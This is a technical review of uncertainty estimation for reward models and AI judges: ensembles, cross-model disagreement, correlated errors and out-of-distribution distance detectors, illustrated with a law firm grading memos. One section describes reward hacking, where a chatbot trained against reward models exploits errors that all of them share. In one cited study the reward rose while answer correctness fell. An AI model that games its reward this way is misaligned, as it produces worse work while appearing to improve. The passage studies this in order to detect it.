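| Eight low-rank adapters | Eight sets of extra weights | Eight passes |
| 20 dropout patterns before the last layer | One model | One pass with the last layer run 20 times, plus a pass through the original model if rewards come from probabilities |
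| Bayesian last layer | One linear head | One pass, plus a matrix product |

Applying dropout throughout a network would require a full pass for each dropout pattern. The researchers applied it only before the last layer, but still found that both this method and the adapters took too much compute to run on models above 4 billion parameters.

### Separating disagreement from doubt

When the members return probabilities, one can split their total uncertainty into two parts. For two labels, let $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ be the entropy in bits, and let $\bar p$ be the average of the members' probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$. Then

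$$\underbrace{h(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(p_k)}_{\text{members' own doubt}} + \underbrace{\Big(h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(p_k)\Big)}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

Suppose two safety classifiers each give a probability that a message is unsafe.

| Probabilities | Average | Total | Own doubt | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |
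| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 | 0 |

The average is 0.5 in each of the first two rows, so the average alone cannot distinguish two confident classifiers that contradict each other from two undecided ones. Researchers usually treat disagreement between classifiers as epistemic uncertainty and the uncertainty in each classifier's own score as aleatoric. This is only an approximation, because two badly trained classifiers might return 0.5 for every message, even the clear ones. If the message in the last row is harmless, both classifiers are wrong and neither kind of uncertainty shows it.

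Variance splits in the same way for numerical grades. If one grader's distribution has a mean of 60 and another's has a mean of 80, each with a standard deviation of 5, the total variance is 125. Disagreement between the graders accounts for 100 of that, and the spread within each grader's distribution accounts for 25.

Reward models usually return a single number without an uncertainty estimate, so any spread in the rewards from an ensemble is disagreement between its members.

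### How the cheaper methods perform

In February 2026, *RewardUQ* tested the four methods on models that compare answers. Each model started as either a Qwen3 general language model with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or a Skywork-Reward-V2 model with up to 8 billion, which had already been trained to score answers. The researchers trained the models on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench.

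The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but the 20 heads beat it after training on the UltraFeedback dataset. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. Both methods that leave the network unchanged did much better with a Skywork model, whose embeddings already contained the information needed to score answers. With plain Qwen3, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adjust the network.

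Part of this result comes from the way the researchers ranked the methods. Let $T$ and $F$ be the numbers of pairs that a model orders correctly and incorrectly, and let $CT$ and $CF$ be the numbers of those that it orders confidently, meaning that the two reward intervals don't overlap. The ranking score is

$$\frac{CT}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{CF}{F + 0.2T}.$$

A better starting model can raise the ranking score just by making fewer mistakes, even if its uncertainty is no better at separating correct orderings from incorrect ones. For example, a model that orders 80 of 100 pairs correctly, and is confident about half of the correct ones and a fifth of the incorrect ones, scores 0.37. If it ordered 90 pairs correctly and was confident about the same proportions, it would score 0.42.

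The smallest models' preference probabilities clustered near 0.5, and those further from 0.5 were slightly overconfident. Larger models scored better, but with diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to growing overconfidence. A small scoring model that gives probabilities near 0.5 for most pairs leaves a user few confident verdicts to accept.

An ensemble may also be unnecessary when the training data contain numerical scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict several quantiles of the score for a single answer. The median serves as the score, and the width of an interval around it serves as the trust signal. The paper uses a separate calibration set to find how many gaps between neighbouring quantiles the interval must span to contain the true score 90 percent of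 the time.

They then measured the average error on the half of the test answers that each method ranked as most reliable. The errors below are on each dataset's own scale.

| How the half was chosen | HelpSteer (helpfulness) | UltraFeedback (overall quality) | PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.595 | 0.832 | 0.206 |
| Dropout | 0.506 | 0.717 | 0.135 |
| Ensemble of separate models | 0.509 | 0.507 | 0.167 |
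| Quantile intervals | 0.423 | 0.461 | 0.016 |

Quantile intervals had the lowest error on all three datasets. However, each method also made its own predictions, so a low error could come from better scores as well as from a better choice of which scores to trust. The test also suited quantile intervals, which reflect how much scores vary among similar training answers. That variation is mostly aleatoric uncertainty. An ensemble is meant to detect gaps in the training data, but few test answers fell into such gaps because they came from the same datasets as the training answers. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift in the documents could make their intervals less reliable.

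### Panels of unrelated models

An ensemble can also combine scoring models from different developers. The user then doesn't have to train any of them, and they have less in common than 20 heads on one network.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested disagreement between models that themselves generated answers, translations and summaries. They used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama to decide which outputs were correct. For each model, they compared two trust signals, each based on ten outputs. The first was the variation among outputs from that model alone. The second was the average difference in meaning between its outputs and those of the whole panel, with two outputs from each model.

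Averaged over the five models, the panel signal had the higher AUROC on every task. The gain was 0.15 on questions that require combining several documents, 0.13 on translation from German, and smaller on school mathematics and questions about common misconceptions. The panel was especially useful for detecting mistakes that a model makes consistently. Among the 5 percent of outputs that varied least across repeated attempts by the same model, the wrong ones differed much more from other models' outputs than the right ones did.

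Disagreement between models worked poorly on news summaries, because two good summaries of an article can say different things. This is less of a problem in grading, because a document has only a narrow range of reasonable grades. But graders can differ in severity, and if one always scores 15 points below another, they will disagree on every memo, even when neither has misread it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) therefore shifts and rescales each judge's scores before comparing them, using separate documents to choose the adjustment.

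Ba and colleagues developed a panel method called SCUR (Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk), published in October 2026, for judges that compare or check answers. It needs no correct answers. Let $p_{ij}$ be judge $j$'s probability that option A is better for item $i$. SCUR fits

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j q_i + b_j + \text{prompt effects} + \text{noise},$$

where $q_i$ is the preference that the panel shares, $a_j$ is how strongly judge $j$ follows it, and $b_j$ is that judge's general leaning towards A. Using this model, SCUR predicts each judge's probability from the other judges' responses and calculates three signals:

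- The panel's uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction, and is highest when the panel favours neither option.
- The mismatch signal compares each judge's own probability with the prediction, using cross-entropy. If a judge gives A a probability of 0.95 and the others imply 0.9, that judge contributes 0.22. If the others imply 0.2, the contribution is 1.54.
- Sensitivity is how far the fitted model expects the probabilities to move when the answers swap places or the rubric changes.

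Each signal then becomes a percentile between 0 and 1, relative to a set of unlabelled items. With percentiles $z^U$, $z^C$ and $z^S$, the risk is

$$1 - \big[(1-z^U)(1-z^C)(1-z^S)\big]^{1/3}.$$

One very high percentile is enough to make the risk high. In one case from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, all the judges chose the wrong answer. Their uncertainty and mismatch were unremarkable, but their sensitivity was among the highest in the collection, so the risk was 0.967.

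The table shows results on items not used for fitting. The "vote split" column gives the AUROC of plain disagreement between the judges' verdicts.

| Benchmark | Judges | Error of majority vote | AUROC, vote split | AUROC, average probability | AUROC, SCUR | Error in SCUR's most trusted half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 34.3% | 0.625 | 0.674 | 0.696 | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | 6 | 19.4% | 0.667 | 0.728 | 0.732 | 7.9% |
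| MMLU | 17 | 23.0% | 0.744 | 0.787 | 0.794 | 6.2% |
| LLMBar | 5 | 37.1% | 0.585 | 0.623 | 0.654 | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 5 | 21.0% | 0.523 | 0.553 | 0.632 | 16.0% |

Most of the improvement over the vote split usually comes from simply averaging the judges' probabilities and taking the entropy of the average. SCUR adds a little more on the three large benchmarks. It adds the most on LLMEval², but that result is very uncertain because each trial has only 40 test items. Only one of the five judges for LLMBar and LLMEval² was small, with 7 billion parameters.

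SCUR's advantage is clearer when the votes carry no information. Ba and colleagues compared only items on which the same judges had voted the same way, which fixes the AUROC of the vote split at 0.5. SCUR's AUROC averaged 0.693, compared with 0.610 for the entropy of the average probability. So when judges agree on a wrong verdict, their probabilities, or their response to swapped answers, can still give some sign of the error.

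The law firm could use such a method without paying lawyers for grades, but it would need many ungraded memos. Ba and colleagues used half of each collection to fit the model and another 30 percent to set the percentiles. On the two smallest benchmarks, they also collected 30 judgments per item, from five judges, two answer orders and three rubrics.

### Mistakes that all the members make

An ensemble gives no warning when all its members make the same confident mistake. Afrin and Shihab describe the problem by writing member $j$'s error as $e_j = c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all $J$ members and $u_j$ is the member's own. If these parts are independent and average zero, then

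$$\text{Var}(\text{error of the average}) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u).$$

Disagreement here is the variance of the members' scores for one document. The common error $c$ doesn't affect it at all. Consider two panels of five memo graders, with all figures in points:

| Panel | Typical common error | Typical individual error | Typical spread of scores | Typical error of the average |
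|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graders trained on the same essays | 10 | 3 | 2.7 | 10.1 |
| Graders with unrelated errors | 0 | 10 | 8.9 | 4.5 |

A firm that preferred the panel with less disagreement would choose the one whose average is less accurate.

Adding members helps little if their errors are correlated. With equal error variances and an average correlation of $\rho$, a panel of $J$ members is as accurate as

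$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At $\rho = 0.5$, ten members are worth 1.8 independent members, and even a thousand are worth slightly less than two.

No calculation on the scores alone can detect an error that all the graders share. Suppose all five graders give a memo 85. The memo may deserve 85, or it may deserve 60 and all five may have overrated it. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires information from outside the panel or an extra assumption about the errors.

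A lawyer's grade can help reveal errors that the graders share, but the lawyer can also be wrong. If the lawyer marks a memo 10 points too low, all five graders appear to have overrated it by 10 points, which looks exactly like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that a second reference with independent mistakes solves this problem. With two lawyers, one measures the graders' errors against each lawyer's grades and calculates the covariance between the two sets of measurements. The lawyers' independent mistakes cancel out of this covariance on average.

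Different models often make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had five models rate texts, including learners' essays, against written rubrics. Two of them, the commercial model Jev and Perplexity's 27-billion-parameter Decider, were "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. The other three were general language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. When Jev was wrong and most confident, 96.0 percent of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if their errors were independent. The figures for the Decider were 86.5 and 47.9 percent. Comparing Jev with one of these language models would therefore have missed nearly all of Jev's most confident errors.

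On the learners' essays, the judges' average agreement with each other was 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with the human ratings was only 0.18. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that the human raters may have followed conventions that were not in the written rubrics. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes could then be reasonable readings of the rubric that they all shared. The scores are still wrong for a user who needs to match the raters, and the user cannot detect this from the judges' agreement.

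Choosing scoring models from different developers should make their errors somewhat less correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on multiple-choice questions, models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or base architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so replacing weak models with strong ones may make the errors more correlated.

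### When people optimise texts for a high score

Suppose a trainee has a chatbot write 100 versions of a memo and submits the one that a grader scores highest. That version is probably better than average, but the grader has probably also overrated it, because a memo can get the top score through a grading error as well as through quality. Developers do the same thing on a larger scale when they train a chatbot against a reward model. If the reward rises without a matching rise in quality, they call it reward hacking.

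Afrin and Shihab give an upper limit on how much a panel is expected to overrate the highest-scoring of $K$ versions. The limit is $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ if the panel's average score is unbiased on the task and large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with variance $v$. For a typical error of 5 points, this comes to 8 points for 4 versions, 15 for 100 and 21 for 10,000. Adding graders lowers $v$ only by averaging out their individual errors, so an extensive search can still exploit the errors they share.

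Afrin and Shihab cite work from 2023 and 2024 in which ensembles of reward models often reduced reward hacking, especially when the members already differed before their training as reward models. They also cite Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) described five forms of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent, because every member rated the resulting texts as better. In one of them, training against the ensemble doubled the length of the outputs. According to the paper, training moves the chatbot towards unusual texts, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

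*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a chatbot trained against a growing ensemble of scoring models approaches the best achievable result if the models' errors average out. If the models share a bias, the chatbot instead approaches the result that their biased average scores highest. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found this problem of shared bias in an experiment on school mathematics. The reward rose more smoothly with several evaluators than with one, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The trained model had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted even when the solution was wrong.

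Disagreement can still help when the members' errors are independent. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a choice among three options with noisy rewards. Optimising the rewards directly left the system worse than before in 39 percent of trials, compared with 0.15 percent when the optimiser also accounted for each reward's uncertainty. But the simulated errors were independent, and the optimiser knew their exact variances. An ensemble has to estimate those variances from disagreement, which misses any errors its members share.

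It is less clear whether disagreement rises as reward hacking gets worse. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model against three reward models of 1.7 billion parameters each, under three conditions. Average disagreement was 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09, and their measure of cumulative damage was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8. Both rose, but between the last two conditions the damage more than tripled while disagreement barely changed. Three conditions are very few, and the paper is inconsistent about its main measure. It defines the gap as reward minus true performance but treats a negative gap as a sign that the reward is too high.

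If the firm's trainees know that models grade their memos, some will probably learn what earns high scores. Lawyers should then check a sample of the highest-scoring memos, including some on which all the models agree.

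## Measuring how far a document lies from the training documents

Five grading models trained on the same school essays may all overrate a legal memo, and their scores would not show that the training data contained no memos. A distance detector checks for this directly by comparing the memo's embedding with those of the training documents. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) treats such distances as signals of familiarity, not of confidence in a response. Whether the model scores unfamiliar documents wrongly has to be tested separately.

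### Building a detector

The developer runs every training document through the scoring model and saves its embedding $z_i$, usually the average of the token vectors in one of the last layers. From the $n$ embeddings, the developer calculates a mean and a covariance matrix, which records how widely the embeddings spread in each direction:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top.$$

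The Mahalanobis distance of a new document with embedding $z$ is

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

This distance is measured in standard deviations. Suppose embeddings have only two entries, which are uncorrelated and have mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The point (3, 0) is at distance 3/2 = 1.5, and the point (0, 1.5) is at distance 1.5/0.5 = 3. The second point is closer to the mean in ordinary distance (1.5 against 3), but it is more unusual because the training documents vary less in that direction.

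The last step is to choose a threshold. The developer measures the distances of familiar documents that were not used to fit $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, since the distances of documents used for fitting tend to be slightly too small. With 1,000 held-out school essays, setting the threshold at the 950th smallest distance passes 95 percent of them. In the two-entry example, if the embeddings are normally distributed, the threshold would be about 2.45, so (3, 0) would pass and (0, 1.5) would be flagged.

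Choosing the threshold requires no out-of-distribution documents or grades, which makes the method easy to apply. But the 95 percent figure only sets the rate of false alarms on essays, so it can't be used to predict how many memos the detector will catch.

For a classifier, the developer calculates a mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all classes, then measures a document's distance to the nearest mean. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) does this for a safety classifier, with one mean for safe training texts and another for unsafe ones. A text far from both counts as out-of-distribution.

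### Scorers without classes

A grader that scores from 0 to 100 has no classes, so the simplest choice is a single mean and covariance for all the training documents. *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models* (Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach with models that translate, summarise and answer questions, which also have no classes.

A single mean can be misleading when the training documents form more than one cluster. Suppose half the school essays are personal stories, with embeddings near −3 in some direction, and half are science reports, with embeddings near 3. The mean is 0, where there are no essays, yet a memo with an embedding there gets the smallest possible distance. In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) object that the method assumes a single cluster, and they found that this assumption fails for models that generate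 text. A developer could instead calculate a mean for each essay topic or grade band, although grade bands may not form separate clusters.

Fine-tuning a model on classes also makes out-of-distribution texts easier to detect, which fine-tuning on a numerical scale may not do. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with well under a billion parameters, to sort short requests to a virtual assistant into 150 types. The embeddings formed tight, well-separated clusters, and Mahalanobis distance detected requests of other types with an AUROC of 0.984. The method may therefore work less well for graders than for classifiers like this one.

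### What the variants repair

Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction, including many that carry no useful information. With 1,000 independent directions, the squared distance of a familiar document averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. A shift of 5 standard deviations in a single direction raises a foreign document's average squared distance by only 25, so AUROC would be about 0.65.

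Relative Mahalanobis distance reduces this noise. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, subtract the squared distance to a background distribution, which they fit to all the training data without regard to class:

$$\text{relative distance} = \min_k \big[d_k(z)^2 - d_0(z)^2\big].$$

In directions where the classes look alike, the two distances are nearly equal, so subtracting one from the other cancels them. On the same kind of assistant requests, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920 for BERT, another small language network, when it had not been fine-tuned. After fine-tuning, plain distance did just as well (0.979 against 0.976), probably because training had already removed most of the uninformative directions. The subtraction also removes useful evidence if memos differ from essays in a direction in which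 all the classes of essay look alike.

With no classes, $d_k$ and $d_0$ are the same distance and the formula always gives zero, so the background has to come from other documents. The version in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* uses a broad, general-purpose collection of text, which separates documents that are unusual for this task from documents that would be unusual anywhere. An essay garbled by a scanning error might be far from both the training documents and the general collection and so go undetected, although the grader may well mishandle it.

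Nearest-neighbour detectors score a document by its distance to the $k$-th closest training document. They need no assumption about the shape of the data, so a memo that falls between the stories and the science reports would correctly get a large distance. The developer has to store every training embedding and search them all for each new document.

Data depth measures how central a document is. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, project all the embeddings onto $m$ random directions. If $F_j(z)$ is the share of training documents that lie at or below the new document in direction $j$, then

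$$\text{depth}(z) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min\{F_j(z),\,1-F_j(z)\}.$$

If 30 of 1,000 training documents lie below a document in some direction, its depth in that direction is 0.03. A document in the exact middle has a depth of 0.5. Calculating depth doesn't require assuming that the documents are normally distributed, or inverting $\Sigma$, which is unreliable when there are few training documents. But a document beyond all the training documents in some direction has a depth of 0 there, whether it is just outside them or far away.

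Their full method had an average AUROC of 0.970 across many BERT-type text classifiers, against 0.938 for Mahalanobis distance. The gain came from combining depth with embeddings averaged over all layers. Depth averaged only 0.926 with the last layer alone, and Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.812 with the averaged layers. Longer fine-tuning usually made out-of-distribution text harder to detect, even after the classifier had stopped improving.

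Likelihood methods measure how probable a text is under a language model. Raw probability is a poor guide because it favours short texts. A likelihood ratio corrects for this by comparing the text's probability under two models. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang et al., 2024) uses a pretrained language model and a version of it fine-tuned on the familiar texts. For example, a school essay might have a log-probability of −900 under the original model and −850 under the fine-tuned one, while a shorter memo has −440 and −450. The fine-tuned model alone makes the memo look more familiar than the essay. The ratio reverses this, because fine-tuning made the essay more probable and the memo less probable. A grader that outputs only a number gives no probabilities for text, so the law firm would need a separate language model fine-tuned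 on school essays.

All the distance and depth methods above depend on the embedding, and averaging token vectors can discard the evidence that a text is unfamiliar. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with texts of two tokens. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while foreign texts have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them. The AP-OOD detector learns which tokens to weight most heavily in each direction, using only familiar texts if no foreign ones are available. This weighting matters for long documents, where one strange paragraph may hardly move the average.

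### Which foreign texts are easy to recognise

Most results from 2021 to 2023 come from small classifiers and translation models. In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa to sort HuffPost headlines into seven topics and tested eight detectors on other texts. The nearest-neighbour detector did best on every set of out-of-distribution texts. More recently, Hofmann and colleagues tested a summariser with under a billion parameters that was trained on BBC news. The table gives AUROCs for detecting out-of-distribution text, using nearest neighbours for the headlines and Mahalanobis distance on the input article for the BBC news.

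| Familiar text | New text | Main change | AUROC | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | CNN and Daily Mail news | publisher | 0.69 | Hofmann and colleagues |
| HuffPost headlines | HuffPost headlines on ten other topics | topic | 0.80 | Baran and colleagues |
| HuffPost headlines | Tweets on similar topics | genre | 0.93 | Baran and colleagues |
| HuffPost headlines | Reviews of films, restaurants and so on | genre and topic | 0.96 to 0.998 | Baran and colleagues |
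| BBC news | Reddit posts | genre | 0.99 | Hofmann and colleagues |
| BBC news | Chat dialogues | genre | 0.998 | Hofmann and colleagues |
| HuffPost headlines | Texts in nine other languages | language | 0.996 | Baran and colleagues |

Texts in a different language or a very different genre were very easy to recognise. Texts of the same genre, but from another publisher or on another topic, were the hardest. The threshold that passed 95 percent of the BBC articles also passed 92 percent of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, but only 0.2 percent of the chat dialogues. A firm that used such a threshold would therefore miss most text that differs only slightly from the training documents.

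Detection seems to depend more on how similar the texts are than on whether the topic, genre or language has changed. When Baran and colleagues trained a classifier on newsgroup posts about one topic (computers, sports or politics) and tested it on posts about another, nearest neighbours scored between 0.95 and 0.98. These topics share far less vocabulary than neighbouring sections of a news site. But Podolskiy and colleagues found that their detector accepted "read my friend's text message" because the classifier had been trained on requests to send messages.

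A foreign language is not always easy to detect either. Darrin and colleagues gave translation models texts in closely related languages, such as Catalan for a model that translates Spanish. Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.92 for detecting changes of language and 0.78 for changes of subject area, such as medical or legal text. With BLOOMZ, a general language model trained on many languages but not specifically on German, the same distance detected German with an AUROC of only 0.66.

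Distance measures gave contradictory results on jumbled words. Baran and colleagues built nonsense headlines from words common to one news category, and nearest-neighbour distance scored only 0.68 on them. Vazhentsev and colleagues shuffled the words of sentences given to a translation model, and Mahalanobis distance detected almost all of them. The results probably differ because a topic classifier can work from the words alone, so its embedding need not record their order, whereas translation depends on word order. A grader trained to judge the quality of an argument could be anywhere between the two in how much word order its embedding records.

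The same translation experiments allow a comparison with ensembles. When a model trained on English news received French text, most ensemble-based signals did worse than guessing, which means they rated the French as more familiar than the English. Mahalanobis distance did best. English comments from Reddit were the hardest texts to detect, though distance and a closely related method still beat the ensembles by a wide margin. (With a second translation model, distance did slightly worse than other methods on both French and Reddit.)

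No detector is best on every dataset. Nearest neighbours did best on the headlines but had an AUROC of only 0.54 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, below Mahalanobis distance. Perplexity, a likelihood-based measure of how improbable the words in the generated summaries are, did worse still on those articles, at 0.42. The token-weighting detector of Hofmann and colleagues reached 0.97, though on one summariser.

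*Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) compared detectors on general-purpose embeddings from language models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Results depended largely on the quality of the embedding, and neural-network detectors did no better than simple ones such as nearest neighbours. A firm whose grader has a poor embedding could therefore use another model's. With that embedding, the firm could check whether a memo is unusual text, but not whether the grader can distinguish the memo from an essay.

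### Length and tight clusters

Some detectors that seem to recognise out-of-distribution text are mostly measuring its length. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested detectors on the internal representations of Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that read the texts but did not score them. One detector separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919. When the comparison used equal numbers of spam and ordinary messages in each range of lengths, its AUROC fell to 0.530, close to guessing. Another detector was less affected, falling from 0.890 to 0.828.

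If the firm's memos are usually much longer than school essays, this kind of detector would correctly flag the long ones but miss a memo as short as an essay. The firm can check for this without grades by comparing memos and essays of similar length.

Foreign texts sometimes get smaller distances than familiar ones, and matching for length does not fix this. Saghir measured distances using nine features that describe how the model's representation of a text changes from layer to layer. For hateful tweets, with ordinary tweets as the familiar group, the AUROC was 0.444. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features, so the features contained useful information, but the distance tended to rank the tweets in the wrong order.

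This can happen because the average squared distance of a group has two parts:

$$\text{average } d^2 = \text{(distance of the group's centre)}^2 + \text{spread around that centre}.$$

Suppose the familiar texts are centred at 0 with a variance of 4, and the foreign texts are centred at 1 with a variance of 1. The average squared distance from 0 is 4 for the familiar texts and 1 + 1 = 2 for the foreign texts. Although the foreign texts' centre is farther from 0, they lie so close together that most of them are nearer to 0 than a typical familiar text.

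The reversal also occurred for ironic tweets (0.435) and, more weakly, for toxic comments from another source (0.467). However, distance ranked spam and jailbreak prompts in the right direction, and none of ten earlier evaluations showed another clear reversal. These were also subtle contrasts between texts of the same genre, so they provide little evidence about wholly different documents. Still, school essays vary widely in topic and skill, while memos written to a firm's template may be very alike, so the firm cannot assume that the memos will get the larger distances. Reversing the ranking would ruin detection where distance works, and the firm cannot tell which case it has without some memos to test.

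### Redrawing the training documents

The mean and covariance are estimated from a sample of essays, so a different sample would give slightly different distances. A document close to the threshold might then fall on the other side of it.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured this effect on images. They redrew the reference images at random 200 times and recorded how much each test image's score varied. Their detector mainly used the ordinary distance to the nearest class mean. For such a detector, the standard deviation of the score is roughly

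$$T \approx \frac{\sigma_u}{\sqrt{n_c}},$$

where $n_c$ is the number of reference items in the nearest class and $\sigma_u$ is that class's standard deviation in the direction of the new item.

In the earlier example with variances 4 and 0.25, 100 reference documents give a $T$ of 0.2 for the point (3, 0) and 0.05 for (0, 1.5). The second point has the larger Mahalanobis distance but the more stable score, because it lies in a direction where the training documents vary little. If the score is roughly normal, the chance that a verdict flips is $\Phi(-\text{margin}/T)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and the margin is the gap between the score and the threshold. With a margin of 0.2, this chance is 16 percent for the first point and about 0.003 percent for the second. Using four times as many reference documents halves $T$.

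Lee and Kang then compared this instability with 11 common detector scores, including Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and maximum probability. Nine of the 11 correlated negatively with instability on both standard image collections tested, so the images scored as most unusual tended to get the most repeatable verdicts. The correlations were modest, between −0.07 and −0.48. The two exceptions measured how widely the reference images were spread near the test image.

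The paper calls the nine scores anti-correlated with reliability because the items with the largest distances have the most stable verdicts. People often read a large distance as uncertainty and set those items aside. When the researchers did this using Mahalanobis distance, the remaining verdicts were less stable than after removing images at random. Stable flags on the farthest memos are welcome for a firm that only wants to flag unfamiliar ones, but it would be a mistake to use distance to measure how far to trust the detector's own verdict.

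The finding may not carry over to text, since the correlation depends on the shape of the embedding. Lee and Kang also measured instability only on their one detector and did not resample each of the 11 scores separately. A stable verdict can still be wrong. But the firm can run the resampling itself by redrawing the school essays with replacement, refitting the detector and its threshold each time, and counting how often each memo's verdict changes.

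## Whether unfamiliar documents are the ones scored wrongly

Suppose the law firm runs the memo grader on 1,000 new documents, and 200 of the scores are wrong. A distance detector flags 300 of the documents as unfamiliar, and the firm accepts the scores for the other 700.

| | Wrong scores | Right scores | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as unfamiliar | 90 | 210 | 300 | 30% |
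| Accepted | 110 | 590 | 700 | 15.7% |
| All documents | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |

The 300 flagged documents include 90 of the 200 wrong scores, or 45 percent. A random selection of 300 would include about 60. The lawyers also have to review the 210 flagged documents that were scored correctly, and the error rate among the accepted scores falls only from 20 to 15.7 percent.

The detector may still have recognised unfamiliar documents perfectly. If the 300 flagged documents are exactly the ones that don't resemble school essays, its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar documents is 1, but its AUROC for detecting wrong scores is only 0.59. Let $s$ be the share of documents that are unfamiliar, $e_u$ and $e_f$ the error rates on unfamiliar and familiar documents, and $e$ the overall error rate. A perfect detector of unfamiliar documents then finds wrong scores with

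$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s(1-s)(e_u - e_f)}{2e(1-e)}.$$

The result depends on the gap $e_u - e_f$. If the grader is as accurate on memos as on essays, the result is 0.5, and a better detector cannot raise it. The error rate among the accepted scores is $e_f$, because the detector does not flag mistakes on familiar documents.

### Why detectors may answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues doubt that these detectors can reliably recognise inputs from a different source than the training data. A detector built on a trained classifier measures whether an input has an unusual embedding or an uncertain label, which is not the same as whether it comes from a different source. Their experiments, mostly on images, show several ways in which these measurements fail to identify an input's source.

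Unfamiliar and familiar inputs can have overlapping embeddings. In one experiment, a small network learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95 percent accuracy and was then given pictures of dogs. Nothing in its training required it to tell cats from dogs, so the dogs' embeddings fell almost entirely among the cats'. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Similarly, a grader that has learned to measure only sentence length and spelling might give a legal memo the embedding of a good essay.

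To see how much of the error came from the embeddings, they also trained a linear classifier on both familiar and foreign images, which a real detector could not do because it has no foreign examples. Even that classifier could not fully separate the harder collections. They treat its remaining error as the minimum for any detector using those embeddings. That is a little too strong, since a non-linear classifier might do better, but the result does suggest that a better distance formula won't remove all the error.

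Embeddings also contain directions that don't help with a particular comparison. When the researchers kept only the directions that best separated one foreign collection, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But those directions made other foreign collections harder to detect, so to choose well, the law firm would have to know in advance what sort of foreign documents to expect.

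Signals based on confidence have different problems, because familiar inputs can be ambiguous and foreign inputs can get confident labels. For example, a familiar photograph may contain several objects that could each supply the label. Confidence separated such photographs from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A network trained on cars and trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks. Across 14 larger image models and three foreign collections, a confidence threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images also accepted 66.5 percent of foreign ones on average.

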